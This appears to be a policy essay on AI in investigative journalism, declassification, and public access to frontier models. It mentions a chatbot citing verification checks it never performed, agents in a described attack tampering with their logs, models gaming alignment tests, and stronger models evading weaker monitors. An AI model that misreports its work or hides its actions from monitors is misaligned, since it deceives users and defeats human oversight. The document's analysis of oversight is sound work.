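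Some forgeries fail simpler tests because of mistakes that a more careful forger would have avoided. A fake email attributed to the politician Nikki Haley was dated Saturday, 7 January 2014, but that day was a Tuesday. A search of the official files also found no such email, though this was weaker evidence because the government's site had broken links and files that disappeared and came back. DW pointed out that pictures supposedly showing Epstein alive in Israel had street signs in nonsensical Hebrew.

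Chatbots can make this problem worse by rejecting real pictures. In a 2025 test, Columbia University's Tow Center asked seven chatbots for the place, date and photographer of ten genuine news photographs. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. Every chatbot labelled at least one real photograph as AI-generated. Microsoft's Copilot attributed a picture of the Myanmar earthquake to a "John Smith" in Moscow and cited checks it had not carried out. Later models may be better, but a government could still use one false "AI-generated" label to dismiss a genuine picture of a bombed school.

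A fact-checker could compare a suspicious email supposedly from the Epstein files with the government's copy, but a leak from an AI company would have no public original to check against. A model that can write convincing test logs would also make a forgery harder to spot.

People also made many mistakes in interpreting genuine documents. University of Wollongong's *Epstein files reveal the power* describes how online mobs and some politicians accused ordinary people whose pictures were in the files only because police had used them in photo line-ups. A spreadsheet of calls to an FBI tip line went viral, mislabelled as Epstein's "client list".

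### Where a stronger model would matter

AI has made some investigations possible. The *Times* used it to score more than six million words of Donald Trump's speeches for traits such as rambling, and to estimate that at least 41% of a sample of posts by Grok, xAI's chatbot, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Grok project had 525,000 images, far too many for people to sort. It used two specialised image-recognition models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, so it did not need the strongest general-purpose model.

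People outside newsrooms may gain more, because AI can write software for them. Luke Igel and Riley Walz built Jmail, which displays Epstein's emails as if in a Gmail inbox, in one five-hour session. Igel put about $10,000 into the site, which had drawn 25 million visitors by mid-February. He told Columbia Journalism Review's *You've Got Jmail* (2026) that such a small team could not have built Jmail's later features without AI coding models. Each email links to the official scan, according to Particle.news' *Jmail Turns Epstein Document Dump Into a Gmail-Style, Searchable Inbox*, so readers can check the text.

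But a BBC listener found one of the biggest stories in the files by searching for initials, shortened names and places. Her search turned up an email suggesting that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, had shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. She sent it to the BBC. Police arrested Mountbatten-Windsor on 19 February on suspicion of misconduct in public office, which is not a finding of guilt. Gretel Kahn of the Reuters Institute describes the case in an article based on interviews at five newsrooms. A stronger model might have found the same email, but somebody would still have had to recognise why it mattered.

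The editors Kahn interviewed mostly described limits that better AI would not remove. The *Miami Herald* was competing with much larger newsrooms and relied on Julie K. Brown, who broke the Epstein story in 2018, to suggest what to look for. George Zornick of the *Guardian* worried that AI might overstate someone's connection to Epstein and expose the paper to legal action. A reporter who finds a mention of a meeting in an email may have to confirm it with flight logs or other records, and a small newspaper may drop a true story because it cannot afford to defend it in court.

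Missing documents are an even firmer limit. *Inconvenient fact about the Epstein files* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in February several news organisations found that the release lacked some records mentioning Trump, and that the Justice Department said it would look into whether it had withheld them improperly. Reporters can sometimes spot such gaps by comparing lists and file numbers, but AI models cannot read unreleased pages. The Jmail team also struggled to obtain the public files because large downloads kept failing, according to Arena Magazine's *You've Got Mail*.

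Better analysis can also do harm. The department had 500 people reviewing the files, yet it published one document six times with different details blacked out in each copy, according to NPR's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026). Software that compares the copies can recover a victim's name as easily as information that officials had no good reason to hide.

For most of this work, then, a newsroom would probably gain more from another experienced reporter or a lawyer than from a model three months newer. The exceptions are jobs where false leads or poor scans make a search impractical, and technical subjects reporters do not understand, such as the microbiology in the Tarn logs.

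### Dependence on AI suppliers

Many of these tools belong to companies that journalists also investigate. The *Times* used its AI toolkit to study Grok's images and more than 3,000 pages of conversations in which ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions. The *Miami Herald* put its Epstein documents into Pinpoint, a free Google product for journalists, and Jmail used Google's Gemini to extract text.

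Uploading documents to Pinpoint gives Google a copy. This hardly matters for public files, but with a leak it could expose a source. In *How to easily dig through the Epstein files yourself*, Lee recommends Pinpoint only for data the user is happy to share with Google and suggests a tool like Aleph for private material. A reporter with leaked Google documents would be foolish to upload them to Pinpoint, whatever the company's privacy policy. ICIJ kept its network of names from the Panama Papers on its own servers for this reason, although it rented Amazon's machines for text extraction.

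A supplier can also change or withdraw a model during an investigation, as OpenAI did with o4-mini-high, for reasons unrelated to the newsroom. The reporters may then be unable to repeat their analysis when the subject of the story challenges it. Google's AI Mode, which performed best in Bellingcat's second trial, was then available only in India, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Newsrooms can avoid much of this by running an open-weight model on their own computers, so that no supplier can see the files or retire the model. But they must either accept lower accuracy or use more powerful hardware. The small open-weight models that Talreja and colleagues tested named the right country only 58–69% of the time. The much larger Kimi K2.5 averaged 3,999 points on Mao and colleagues' championship rounds when it could search the web, close to the best closed models, but it is far too big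 for a reporter's laptop. Its web searches would also go to outside servers, and a search for an unusual phrase from a leaked memo could reveal that someone had leaked it.

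## What does the history of declassification show?

Newsrooms could search the Epstein files only because Congress had ordered the government to publish them. Most secret US records come out more slowly, through declassification, the official decision that a record no longer needs protection. In the best-known cases, release corrected the historical record but came too late for courts, legislators or voters to do much about what the records revealed. The government now has more old records than its staff can read, so the State Department uses machine learning to help decide which ones to release.

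### How a secret record becomes public

Officials classify information according to the harm its release could do. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives the three levels as "Confidential" (damage to national security), "Secret" (serious damage) and "Top Secret" (exceptionally grave damage). Agencies reported that 1,661 officials had the authority to classify new information that fiscal year.

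The same official sets a date for the secrecy to end, up to 25 years away. If the official sets no date, the limit is ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless an agency claims an exemption. An agency can keep a record secret if, for example, release would expose a human source or help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Some exemptions last for 50 or 75 years. Agencies first check the records for exempt material, so the process is not fully automatic.

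Many records contain information from more than one agency. If a State Department cable quotes a CIA report, State has to refer the cable to the CIA, which decides whether to declassify its own part. The same cable can therefore wait in several agencies' review queues.

People who don't want to wait 25 years can ask for a record. In a mandatory declassification review, the requester describes a particular document and the agency has to reconsider its classification. A request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) can cover any agency record, but the Act lets agencies withhold information that is still properly classified. A FOIA requester can sue after a refusal, while someone who loses a mandatory review can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which includes officials from several departments.

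The panel is very slow. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 without a decision, while 34 new ones arrived and about 1,200 were waiting. At that pace the queue would take 50 years to clear. One successful appeal, about US involvement in Laos in 1961, has a case number from 2014. The panel released all or part of 26 of the 33 documents it examined, which suggests that agencies often withhold too much. The sample is small, though, and some of the secrets had presumably become less sensitive by the time the panel reviewed them.

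Politicians can release information much faster. The president can declassify any document from the executive branch. The congressional intelligence committees can vote to publish classified information. The president then has five days to object before the full House or Senate may take up the question.

### The Reynolds accident report

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused on grounds of national security. A trial judge ordered the government to let him read the report in private, and he ruled for the widows when it refused.

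In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three, although none of the justices had seen the report. The decision established the modern state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court, sometimes without a judge inspecting it, if there is a reasonable danger that it would reveal military secrets. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

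The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found a copy for sale online. The report described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own orders required, but contained nothing of substance about the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005, partly because the Air Force's original claim could have referred to the workings of the B-29 itself and so was not clearly false.

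By then the government had relied on the precedent for half a century. The report was short and fairly easy to follow, so a judge could have read and understood it in 1950, which would have done far more for oversight than its release did 50 years later.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 4 August 1964 the US government announced that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. They had attacked one of the ships two days earlier, but the second attack never happened. On 7 August Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against.

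Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, later reviewed the North Vietnamese messages that the agency had intercepted. He concluded in a classified journal in 2001 that NSA staff had misread some of them and then left about 90% of the relevant intercepts out of their reports. Hanyok thought that the misreading was probably an honest mistake but that mid-level officials had covered it up. The NSA released his article in late 2005, a month after the *New York Times* revealed that it existed. The newspaper reported that officials had feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

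The article came too late to affect the Vietnam War. Senate hearings in 1968 had already cast doubt on the second attack, and Congress repealed its authorisation for the war in January 1971. The last few years of secrecy may have mattered more than the first 30. When Congress voted on war with Iraq in October 2002, the NSA had a documented case on file of its own staff distorting the evidence for an earlier war, and hardly any legislators could have known about it.

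### The CORONA satellite images

From 1960 to 1972, American CORONA satellites photographed the Soviet Union, China and much of the rest of the world. In 1961 the pictures helped US intelligence analysts see that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. That October, a senior defence official told the public that the United States was well ahead, but nobody outside the government could check the photographs.

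In February 1995 President Clinton declassified more than 800,000 images from CORONA and two related programmes. Archaeologists have used them because they show the Middle East before dams, towns and modern farming covered many ancient sites. In 2023 a team led by Jesse Casana of Dartmouth College reported that images from CORONA and a later spy satellite showed 396 previously unrecorded forts in Syria and Iraq, probably Roman.

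This was the most successful release of the three, though it helped research more than oversight, since the argument about Soviet missiles had ended more than 30 years earlier. It worked well because Clinton released whole collections. If officials had picked a few hundred pictures of historical interest, they would probably have chosen missile sites and left out the empty stretches of Syrian desert where Casana's team found the forts.

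### The 9/11 records

The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created to advise the president on releasing records, spent years asking for two sets of 9/11 Commission documents. One is a 7,000-word summary of what the president's daily intelligence briefings included about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks, and the other is a collection of interviews with senior officials. In May 2026, the board complained in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that keeping these records secret went against the commission's wishes.

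The Board asked only for the summary because releasing all the briefings would have required several agencies to review a large volume of very sensitive material, according to a post on its blog, *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026). It wrote to the president in 2021, appealed for the summary in 2022, and wrote to President Trump on 30 June 2026.

The government released the summary and five of the interviews on 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026). The five were with Condoleezza Rice, Samuel Berger, Richard Clarke, George Tenet and Michael Scheuer. That day's list did not include the commission's interviews with Bill Clinton or Al Gore, and the Board thinks other records still need review.

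The release came 73 days after the Board's June letter, following nearly two decades of requests. Some of the review may have begun earlier, but a 7,000-word document takes about half an hour to read, so the main obstacle was probably a lack of priority. Both presidents who received the briefings had left office long before the public could judge how they responded.

That day, the CIA also published 71 items from the briefings, which give "a new look" at what it had told the two presidents, according to CBS News' *CIA declassifies dozens of never-before-seen intelligence reports related to 9/11* (2026). In its announcement, the CIA said the items showed its analysts trying to warn of bin Laden's plans despite "sparse, vague, and imperfect information". The agency was describing its own performance, though its account may well be fair. Readers can check that account against the summary, which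 the commission compiled after reviewing all the briefings on these subjects. They could not have done so if the CIA had published only its own selection.

### More records than people can read

Jeffery Charlston, who ran the State Department's review of old records, described the limits of that review in a 2023 article for the American Historical Association. The department can review at most eight million pages a year, a little over one terabyte of data. Clinton's presidential library has about 4 terabytes of digital records, George W. Bush's has 80 and Obama's has 250. The department does not have to review everything in Obama's library, but doing so would take about 200 years.

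Cables, the formal messages between the State Department and its embassies, will cause trouble first. The department had to review just over 100,000 of them a year when Charlston wrote, and will have to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030. Email comes next. The Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) records State officials saying at a public meeting that the number of classified emails doubles every two years and reached 12 million in 2018. Those emails will be 25 years old in 2043.

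### The State Department's machine-learning review

In October 2022, the State Department began a three-month pilot in which five data scientists trained software on human reviewers' past decisions about classified cables from 1995 and 1996. The software learns which features of those cables went with which decision, then gives each new cable a score from 0 to 1. It recommends release below 0.1 and continued secrecy above 0.9, and a person decides the cases in between.

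The team tested the software on cables from 1997, which people had also reviewed, before using it on the 1998 cables. Reviewers read a sample of the 1998 cables, and the data scientists retrained the software on the results, because new subjects had come up that year and the sensitivity of old ones had changed. The software then sorted all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes, a job that would have taken the staff a year.

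| Software's recommendation | Cables from 1998 | Share of total | Correct in tests on 1997 cables | Expected errors without human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 72,891 | 60.0% | 99.29% | About 520 |
| Continued secrecy | 1,427 | 1.2% | 81.43% | About 265 |
| Undecided | 47,218 | 38.9% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The last column assumes that the error rates from the 1997 test carried over to 1998. For the releases, the calculation is

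72,891 × (1 − 0.9929) ≈ 518

Without human checks, the State Department might therefore have released about 520 cables that its reviewers would have withheld, and withheld about 265 that they would have released. Retraining may have changed these rates. An "error" here means only that the software disagreed with a human reviewer, who may have been wrong.

An accuracy of 99.29% is less impressive than it sounds. Eric Stein, the official who proposed the project, told the committee that human reviewers release 98–99% of cables at this age, so a program that approved every cable would be right at least 98% of the time. If reviewers would have withheld 2% of the 1998 cables, or about 2,430, the 520 wrong releases would be more than a fifth of what State wanted to protect.

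Human reviewers check decisions to keep cables secret more thoroughly than decisions to release them. Charlston writes that reviewers confirm every decision to keep a cable secret and see every cable that comes close to that threshold, but check only a random sample of the cables marked for release. A sample measures the error rate well, but reviewers can correct only the errors in it. In a random sample of 1,000 cables, they would expect to find about seven mistakes, and around 510 would remain in the rest.

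Many of the undecided cables were hard for people to judge too, because they were ambiguous or required outside information to assess. The software also did poorly on cables containing information from other agencies, but State has to refer those cables to the agencies anyway.

State's chief data scientist told the committee that the software matched human reviewers' decisions about 96% of the time, and Executive Gov (2023) reported Stein's accuracy figure of 97%. Both seem to be overall rates, so they do not contradict the 99.29% for releases. Stein attributed some of the remaining 3% to problems with the data rather than the software.

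A deeper weakness is that the software imitates earlier reviewers. Stein admitted that the team had treated the reviewers' decisions about the 1995 and 1996 cables as perfect, which he called a risk. If those reviewers were too cautious about one country, the software will be too, and the tests will count those mistakes as correct. The project also exposed inconsistencies in the human reviews that nobody had noticed.

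### What has happened since

The US Department of State has expanded the programme. Its *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the software had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the amount people had to read by 80%. The department published the first of these cables in late 2023 and promised more every month. It was also adapting the software to other kinds of files and had built a tool to match FOIA requests.

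Other agencies are less open. The CIA showed the Board several declassification tools at its headquarters in July 2025, but the Board's annual report does not name them or give their error rates, so the public cannot repeat for the CIA the calculation it can make from State's figures. The Energy Department has a tool that helps staff recognise nuclear secrets. The Air Force has one called Battering Ram, which makes classification rules machine-readable and finds contradictions between them.

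As the volume of records grows, even tiny error rates will produce many mistakes. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) describes a panel of experts who agreed that the government and the public would have to accept some mistakes. They warned that a system with "six sigma" accuracy, usually taken to mean 3.4 errors per million, could still make thousands of mistakes a year. This is plausible, since one estimate from 2010 put the State Department's output at two billion emails a year, and 3.4 errors per million would be 6,800 mistakes.

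Meanwhile, people who ask for records are waiting longer. The Office of Government Information Services' *2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers 25 large agencies, whose combined backlog of FOIA requests rose 27% in a year, from 255,890 to 324,543. Their full-time FOIA staff fell by 16%. The State Department lost 26% of its FOIA staff, and its backlog grew by 28%, to 27,619 requests, even though it was unusually early to use AI.

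Staff cuts do not explain all of this. The Defense Department kept nearly all its FOIA staff, yet its backlog rose by 42%, while the Treasury lost 39% of its staff and its backlog hardly changed. But the Small Business Administration increased its FOIA staff by half and cut its backlog by 73%, so hiring can evidently still reduce a backlog.

In a survey in early 2025, 18.6% of agencies said they used AI or machine learning on FOIA requests, and more are trying it. In November 2026 the health department was testing AI in the hope of making its FOIA programme more efficient and responsive (Robles, 2026, *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*). Dent (2026) warns in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that agencies might end up withholding even more.

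Stein had a similar worry in 2023. The Act lets agencies withhold some internal advice only if they can foresee harm from releasing it, and Stein said people feared that a model would apply this exemption to everything. State's software could find names and email addresses to black out, but it could not judge whether releasing advice would cause harm. Today's models interpret text much better, but if an agency instructs them to be cautious, they may still redact too much and do it faster.

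### What outsiders found in released cables

Outsiders have used machine learning on diplomatic cables too, mainly to study secrecy. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), Souza, Coelho and colleagues, including the historian Matthew Connelly, worked with nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. They trained several algorithms to predict from a cable's text, subject, sender and recipient whether officials had originally classified it. Together the algorithms identified 90% of the classified cables, with false positives below 11%.

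These results are not comparable with State's because Souza and colleagues predicted whether an official had classified a cable when it was new, while State's software predicts whether a reviewer would still withhold it 25 years later. They also had a harder job because they could read only what the government had released. For 410,539 cables, they had basic details such as the date and subject but no text. Another 128,026 cables that archivists had meant to keep were missing their text, partly because State lost data when it changed computer systems. The National Archives says someone deleted some of them on purpose.

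The gaps were less damaging than they might have been, because the basic details of the withdrawn and released cables could be compared. Officials had originally marked 5.2% of the withdrawn cables as secret, compared with 5.3% of the released ones. Many of the withdrawn cables were apparently held back to protect people's privacy.

Souza and colleagues also used the cables to test Jimmy Carter's 1977 promise that his foreign policy would be open, in contrast to that of Henry Kissinger, the previous secretary of state. They found that the overall level of secrecy hardly changed in Carter's first two years. No single leaked or declassified document could have established that. Voters might have wanted to know it when they voted Carter out in 1980, but the analysis appeared 36 years later.

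When the algorithms disagreed with officials, the officials were sometimes wrong. The team found many cables that seemed overclassified and others that seemed underclassified. It noted that nobody had run a controlled experiment to see how often officials agree on what to classify. Such an experiment would help in judging the State Department's software, since nobody can expect it to agree with human reviewers more often than they agree with one another.

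Outside analysis can also threaten secrets that deserve protection. One expert on the Board's panel had heard that people were using AI to fill in the blacked-out parts of documents. The evidence is anecdotal, and a model's guess may be plausible but wrong. Still, agencies will probably become more cautious if they think stronger models can undo their redactions.

### Delay and selection in AI oversight

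Declassification is far too slow for overseeing frontier models, which soon become outdated. If the NSA classified its AI tests in August 2026 for the full 25 years, the public would first see them in 2051.

FOIA is faster but still slow. The State Department took an average of 190 days to process a request in 2024. At that speed, someone who asked for records about GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, when OpenAI began its limited preview, would get an answer in January 2027, almost six months after the general release. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, may be faster or slower, but it lost a quarter of its full-time FOIA staff in fiscal year 2025 and its backlog grew by 40%.

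Most of the important records belong to companies, which these rules do not cover. No law makes a developer's test logs public after 25 years, and the public cannot use FOIA to get them from the developer. Documents that a developer gives to a regulator become agency records, but FOIA exempts confidential business information. Tarn could keep the records of its 38 discarded trials secret forever or delete them.

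Selective release is therefore a greater danger with developers than with agencies. People could challenge the CIA's account of its warnings about bin Laden because an independent commission had already read the briefings. METR and Redwood had a similar role in the Hugging Face case, but only for the one week that OpenAI let them examine.

### Who controls the reviewing tool?

The State Department decides what its software learns from, where to set the cutoffs and how many releases people check. Lowering the cutoff for release from 0.1 to 0.05 would send more cables to human reviewers and delay their publication, and people outside the department might not notice.

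Outsiders cannot run the same cables through a model of their own. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) forbids agency staff to put classified information into any AI system connected to the internet or to computers not approved for such material. The rule is sensible, but it means that no one can use a public model, however good, to check a decision to withhold a cable, because checking it requires lawful access to the text.

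The State Department's Historical Advisory Committee, a group of outsiders that includes a representative of the American Historical Association, used to receive regular updates on efforts to speed up declassification. In August 2025 the department cancelled the committee's September and December meetings, according to *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025).

AI developers could use similar tools when they disclose records. A company might have its own model remove sensitive passages from transcripts before investigators see them, and the investigators would not know what the model had removed or how often it was wrong. To check the model, they would need its error rates and a random sample of the original transcripts.

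A list of what has been withheld would also help, and it need not reveal secrets. Souza and colleagues could count the missing cables because the State Department had released their dates and subjects. A public list of Tarn's trials, even one giving only their numbers and dates, would have shown that Tarn left out 38 of them.

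## Does democratic oversight of AI require public access to strong models?

Even with a public list of Tarn's trials, somebody would still have to get hold of the missing transcripts and understand them. Supporters of wide release think outsiders will increasingly need strong AI models of their own to do this. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Democratic oversight needs findings that do not rest on the word of the party under scrutiny.
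2. Reaching such findings increasingly takes strong AI.
3. Overseers cannot rely on tools that this party controls or could withhold.
4. Therefore the public needs access to strong AI models.

The conclusion does not follow, even if all three premises are true. They establish at most that overseers need strong tools from someone other than the party they oversee. An auditor, a court's expert or a parliamentary committee could use those tools on the public's behalf. The case for public access depends on a further premise, that people cannot safely leave oversight to a few official overseers. Democratic theory offers some support for this premise.

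### Contestability

Political theorists call a decision contestable if the people it affects can challenge it with some hope of changing it. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) apply this idea to AI companies. They draw on Robert Dahl, who was interested in how much opposition incumbents face at elections, and Philip Pettit, who extended the idea to the years between elections, when citizens can take a bad decision to a court or an ombudsman.

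Cohen and Suzor are sceptical of AI companies' own experiments with democracy. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose rules for its model Claude and vote on them. The company usually chooses the questions in such exercises and decides what to do with the answers, and a majority may not notice a harm that falls on a small group. Cohen and Suzor want outsiders to be able to challenge a company without its invitation, though they don't reject consultation.

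They argue that this requires people to be able to organise, power to be divided among several bodies that check one another, and the public to have alternative and independent sources of information. The last condition is close to the first premise of the necessity argument. If a company is the only source of facts about its model, critics can dispute its reasoning but not its facts.

One of Cohen and Suzor's examples is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used software to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, seemed to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 with no pay, and the government sent them a bill. Anyone with a few payslips could find the mistake, but the government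 conceded in court that such debts were unlawful only in 2019, after about three years of public complaints. Cohen and Suzor credit complaints, social media campaigns, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, Senate inquiries, the ombudsman and finally a Royal Commission.

The victims of Australia's robodebt scheme had independent information from the start, and the analysis took minutes. It took most of the three years to get somebody with power to act, and a stronger AI model would hardly have shortened that delay.

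AI companies may be harder to check than a welfare office. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because the science of loss of control is immature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game the test. An AI auditor has to make up many of the rules, whereas a financial auditor applies accounting rules that people have argued over for generations. If only a few people see the evidence, nobody else can tell whether they judged it well. This is a convincing case for publishing the evidence, but it supports public access to strong models only if the public cannot understand the evidence without them.

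### Do independent findings need strong AI?

The second premise is so far false as a claim about investigations in general. Bellingcat traced the MH17 launcher without AI, and most newsrooms working on the Epstein files would have gained more from another experienced reporter than from a slightly newer model.

The claim that oversight requires public access to strong models is more plausible for AI companies, because AI agents produce so much of the evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged 70,000 messages, mostly within about a week. At that rate, agents would produce about 3.6 million messages in a year, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need five working years to read them. Much of the material would also be about software or biology that few reporters understand.

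Even so, an overseer needs only a model good enough to examine the evidence, which can be weaker than the developer's best. Checking is often easier than doing, so a model that could never have planned the attack might still detect a gap in the logs. This fails if a stronger model hides its actions well enough to fool a weaker one, and the agents in the Hugging Face case did tamper with their logs. Nobody has measured how large a lead a model needs before it can usually do this, so it is hard to say how soon overseers might need models as strong as the developer's.

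### Tools that the developer controls

The third premise gained some support in June 2026. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic notified users whenever the model passed a risky request to an older one, unless the filters had flagged the request as possible distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. In those cases, users got weaker answers without warning. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that researchers were shocked, and that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, is less concerned about the policy than about the company's assumption that it was entitled to set one.

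A silent downgrade is worse for an investigator than a refusal. A reporter who is refused can try another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a weaker model may conclude that the files contain nothing of interest. There is no evidence that any developer has done this to journalists or auditors. Anthropic was trying to stop competitors from copying its model, but it clearly had the means to do the same to investigators.

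The premise that overseers need tools independent of the companies they oversee counts against most proposals for public access. A developer controls any model that it runs on its own servers, so forcing Anthropic to sell its best model to everyone would not give anyone an independent way to investigate Anthropic. The premise better supports using a competitor's model or one that runs on the investigator's own computers. Both are already possible. A reporter can investigate OpenAI with Claude, and Hugging Face fought off OpenAI's agents with a Chinese open-weight model. However, competitors might share an interest in hiding something the whole industry does, and governments can order several companies to withdraw models at once. The sensible version of the premise is that overseers shouldn't depend on any single supplier.

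### Proposals to release internal models

Public access to a model lets people use it to analyse other evidence and study the model itself. People who want developers to release their internal models care mainly about the public being able to study them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has proposed a rule that if any of a company's employees can use a model, the public must be able to use it too, through an API (a service that lets outside software send requests to the model). He wants to prevent a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI inside one company without outsiders knowing.

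Kokotajlo made a more modest proposal earlier, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He suggested giving at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored API access to every model a company still uses internally. Companies would also publish their best internal test scores and a "safety case", a document explaining why they think they are not endangering the public, but would keep the weights secret so that terrorists couldn't get them. Kokotajlo once thought openness would set off a reckless race, but came to believe the race was happening anyway, and that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to judge whether the most powerful systems were safe. He guesses that his measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem.

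The equal-access rule cannot work exactly as stated, because employees have to use a model to test whether it is safe to release. The rule needs an exemption for testing, but a company in a hurry could classify much of its work as testing.

Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI research gives the public nothing directly, because a company could keep its model to itself during the wait and afterwards. The proposed period is 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, and Anthropic's own 14-day version could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

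In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes an amendment to change this. The amendment, published on 2 December, would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Companies could take as long as they needed to build safeguards before release. The public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to get ahead while American companies waited. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the version with stricter safeguards, was also on sale.

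Eight days earlier, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* had suggested a similar rule without the 90 days. Under this rule, companies could use only publicly released models for internal research and development.

The table compares the rules for a hypothetical model that finishes training on 1 January 2027 and has safeguards ready for a public release on 1 March. It leaves out safety testing and uses the longer version of Amodei's wait.

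| Rule | Staff can use the model for other work | Staff can use it to build its successor | Public can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 January | 1 January | When the company chooses, if ever |
| Amodei | 1 January | 1 April | When the company chooses, if ever |
| Brinton | 1 January | 1 March | 1 March |
| Patel | 1 January | 30 May | 1 March |
| Kokotajlo | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |

Patel expects companies to release less and less if nobody forces them to release models. Each release requires filters, legal work and training in skills that are useless for AI research, such as slide design, and it may provoke a public backlash about jobs. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's subscriptions. The argument is speculative. It fits Anthropic's current pause on new releases, but Anthropic gives misuse as its reason.

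The amendment leaves the oversight gap in Amodei's rule, since staff could still use an unreleased model for anything except AI research. The public version could also keep the safeguards that stop a journalist from analysing the Tarn conversations. Only Kokotajlo's rule would close the gap, and it would let the journalist do the analysis only if the public got the same settings as the staff.

The rules would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot see which model a company's researchers are using. Someone with access to the company's systems would have to check, so a rule guaranteeing public access would still depend on overseers who can see more than the public can.

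A waiting period wouldn't delay superintelligence by much either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Patel's waiting period starts at release rather than at the end of training, so it would probably cause a longer delay, but a few extra months is still little time for a legislature.

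### Misuse in cyberattacks and biology

A model that can explain 500 conversations about pathogens to a journalist knows a lot about pathogens. Safeguards reduce the danger but do not remove it. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests, and a user tries 1,000 differently worded ones. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

In practice, attempts are not independent, and a company can ban the account long before the thousandth attempt. But the calculation helps explain why many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely release their best models.

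The evidence on biology is mixed and already dated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet on laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps needed to make a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but they are weak evidence about what an expert could do with an unreleased model from late 2026.

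The danger is well established in cybersecurity, because Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws. The Stimson Center argues that restricting such models gains only a little time and that the money would be better spent on fixing software faster. It criticizes the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. In June it predicted that an open model would have Mythos's abilities within a year. That seems about right, since by December the leading open-weight model had matched Fable 5.1 on a general index, although open-weight models were further behind on hacking. But a delay of several months is valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems, and the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos.

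Patel replies that if a company does not trust its safeguards enough to give the public access to a model, it should not let that model build a more capable one. In Patel's view, the internal use is more dangerous than public access.

The comparison works when the danger comes from the model. A model with hidden aims is a threat inside the data centre too, and monitors that miss a user's weapons project might well miss sabotage by the model. The comparison works much less well when the danger comes from the user. A model that does whatever anyone asks may be safe with a vetted engineer and very dangerous with a terrorist, so a company could reasonably trust the model with internal research and still refuse to sell it.

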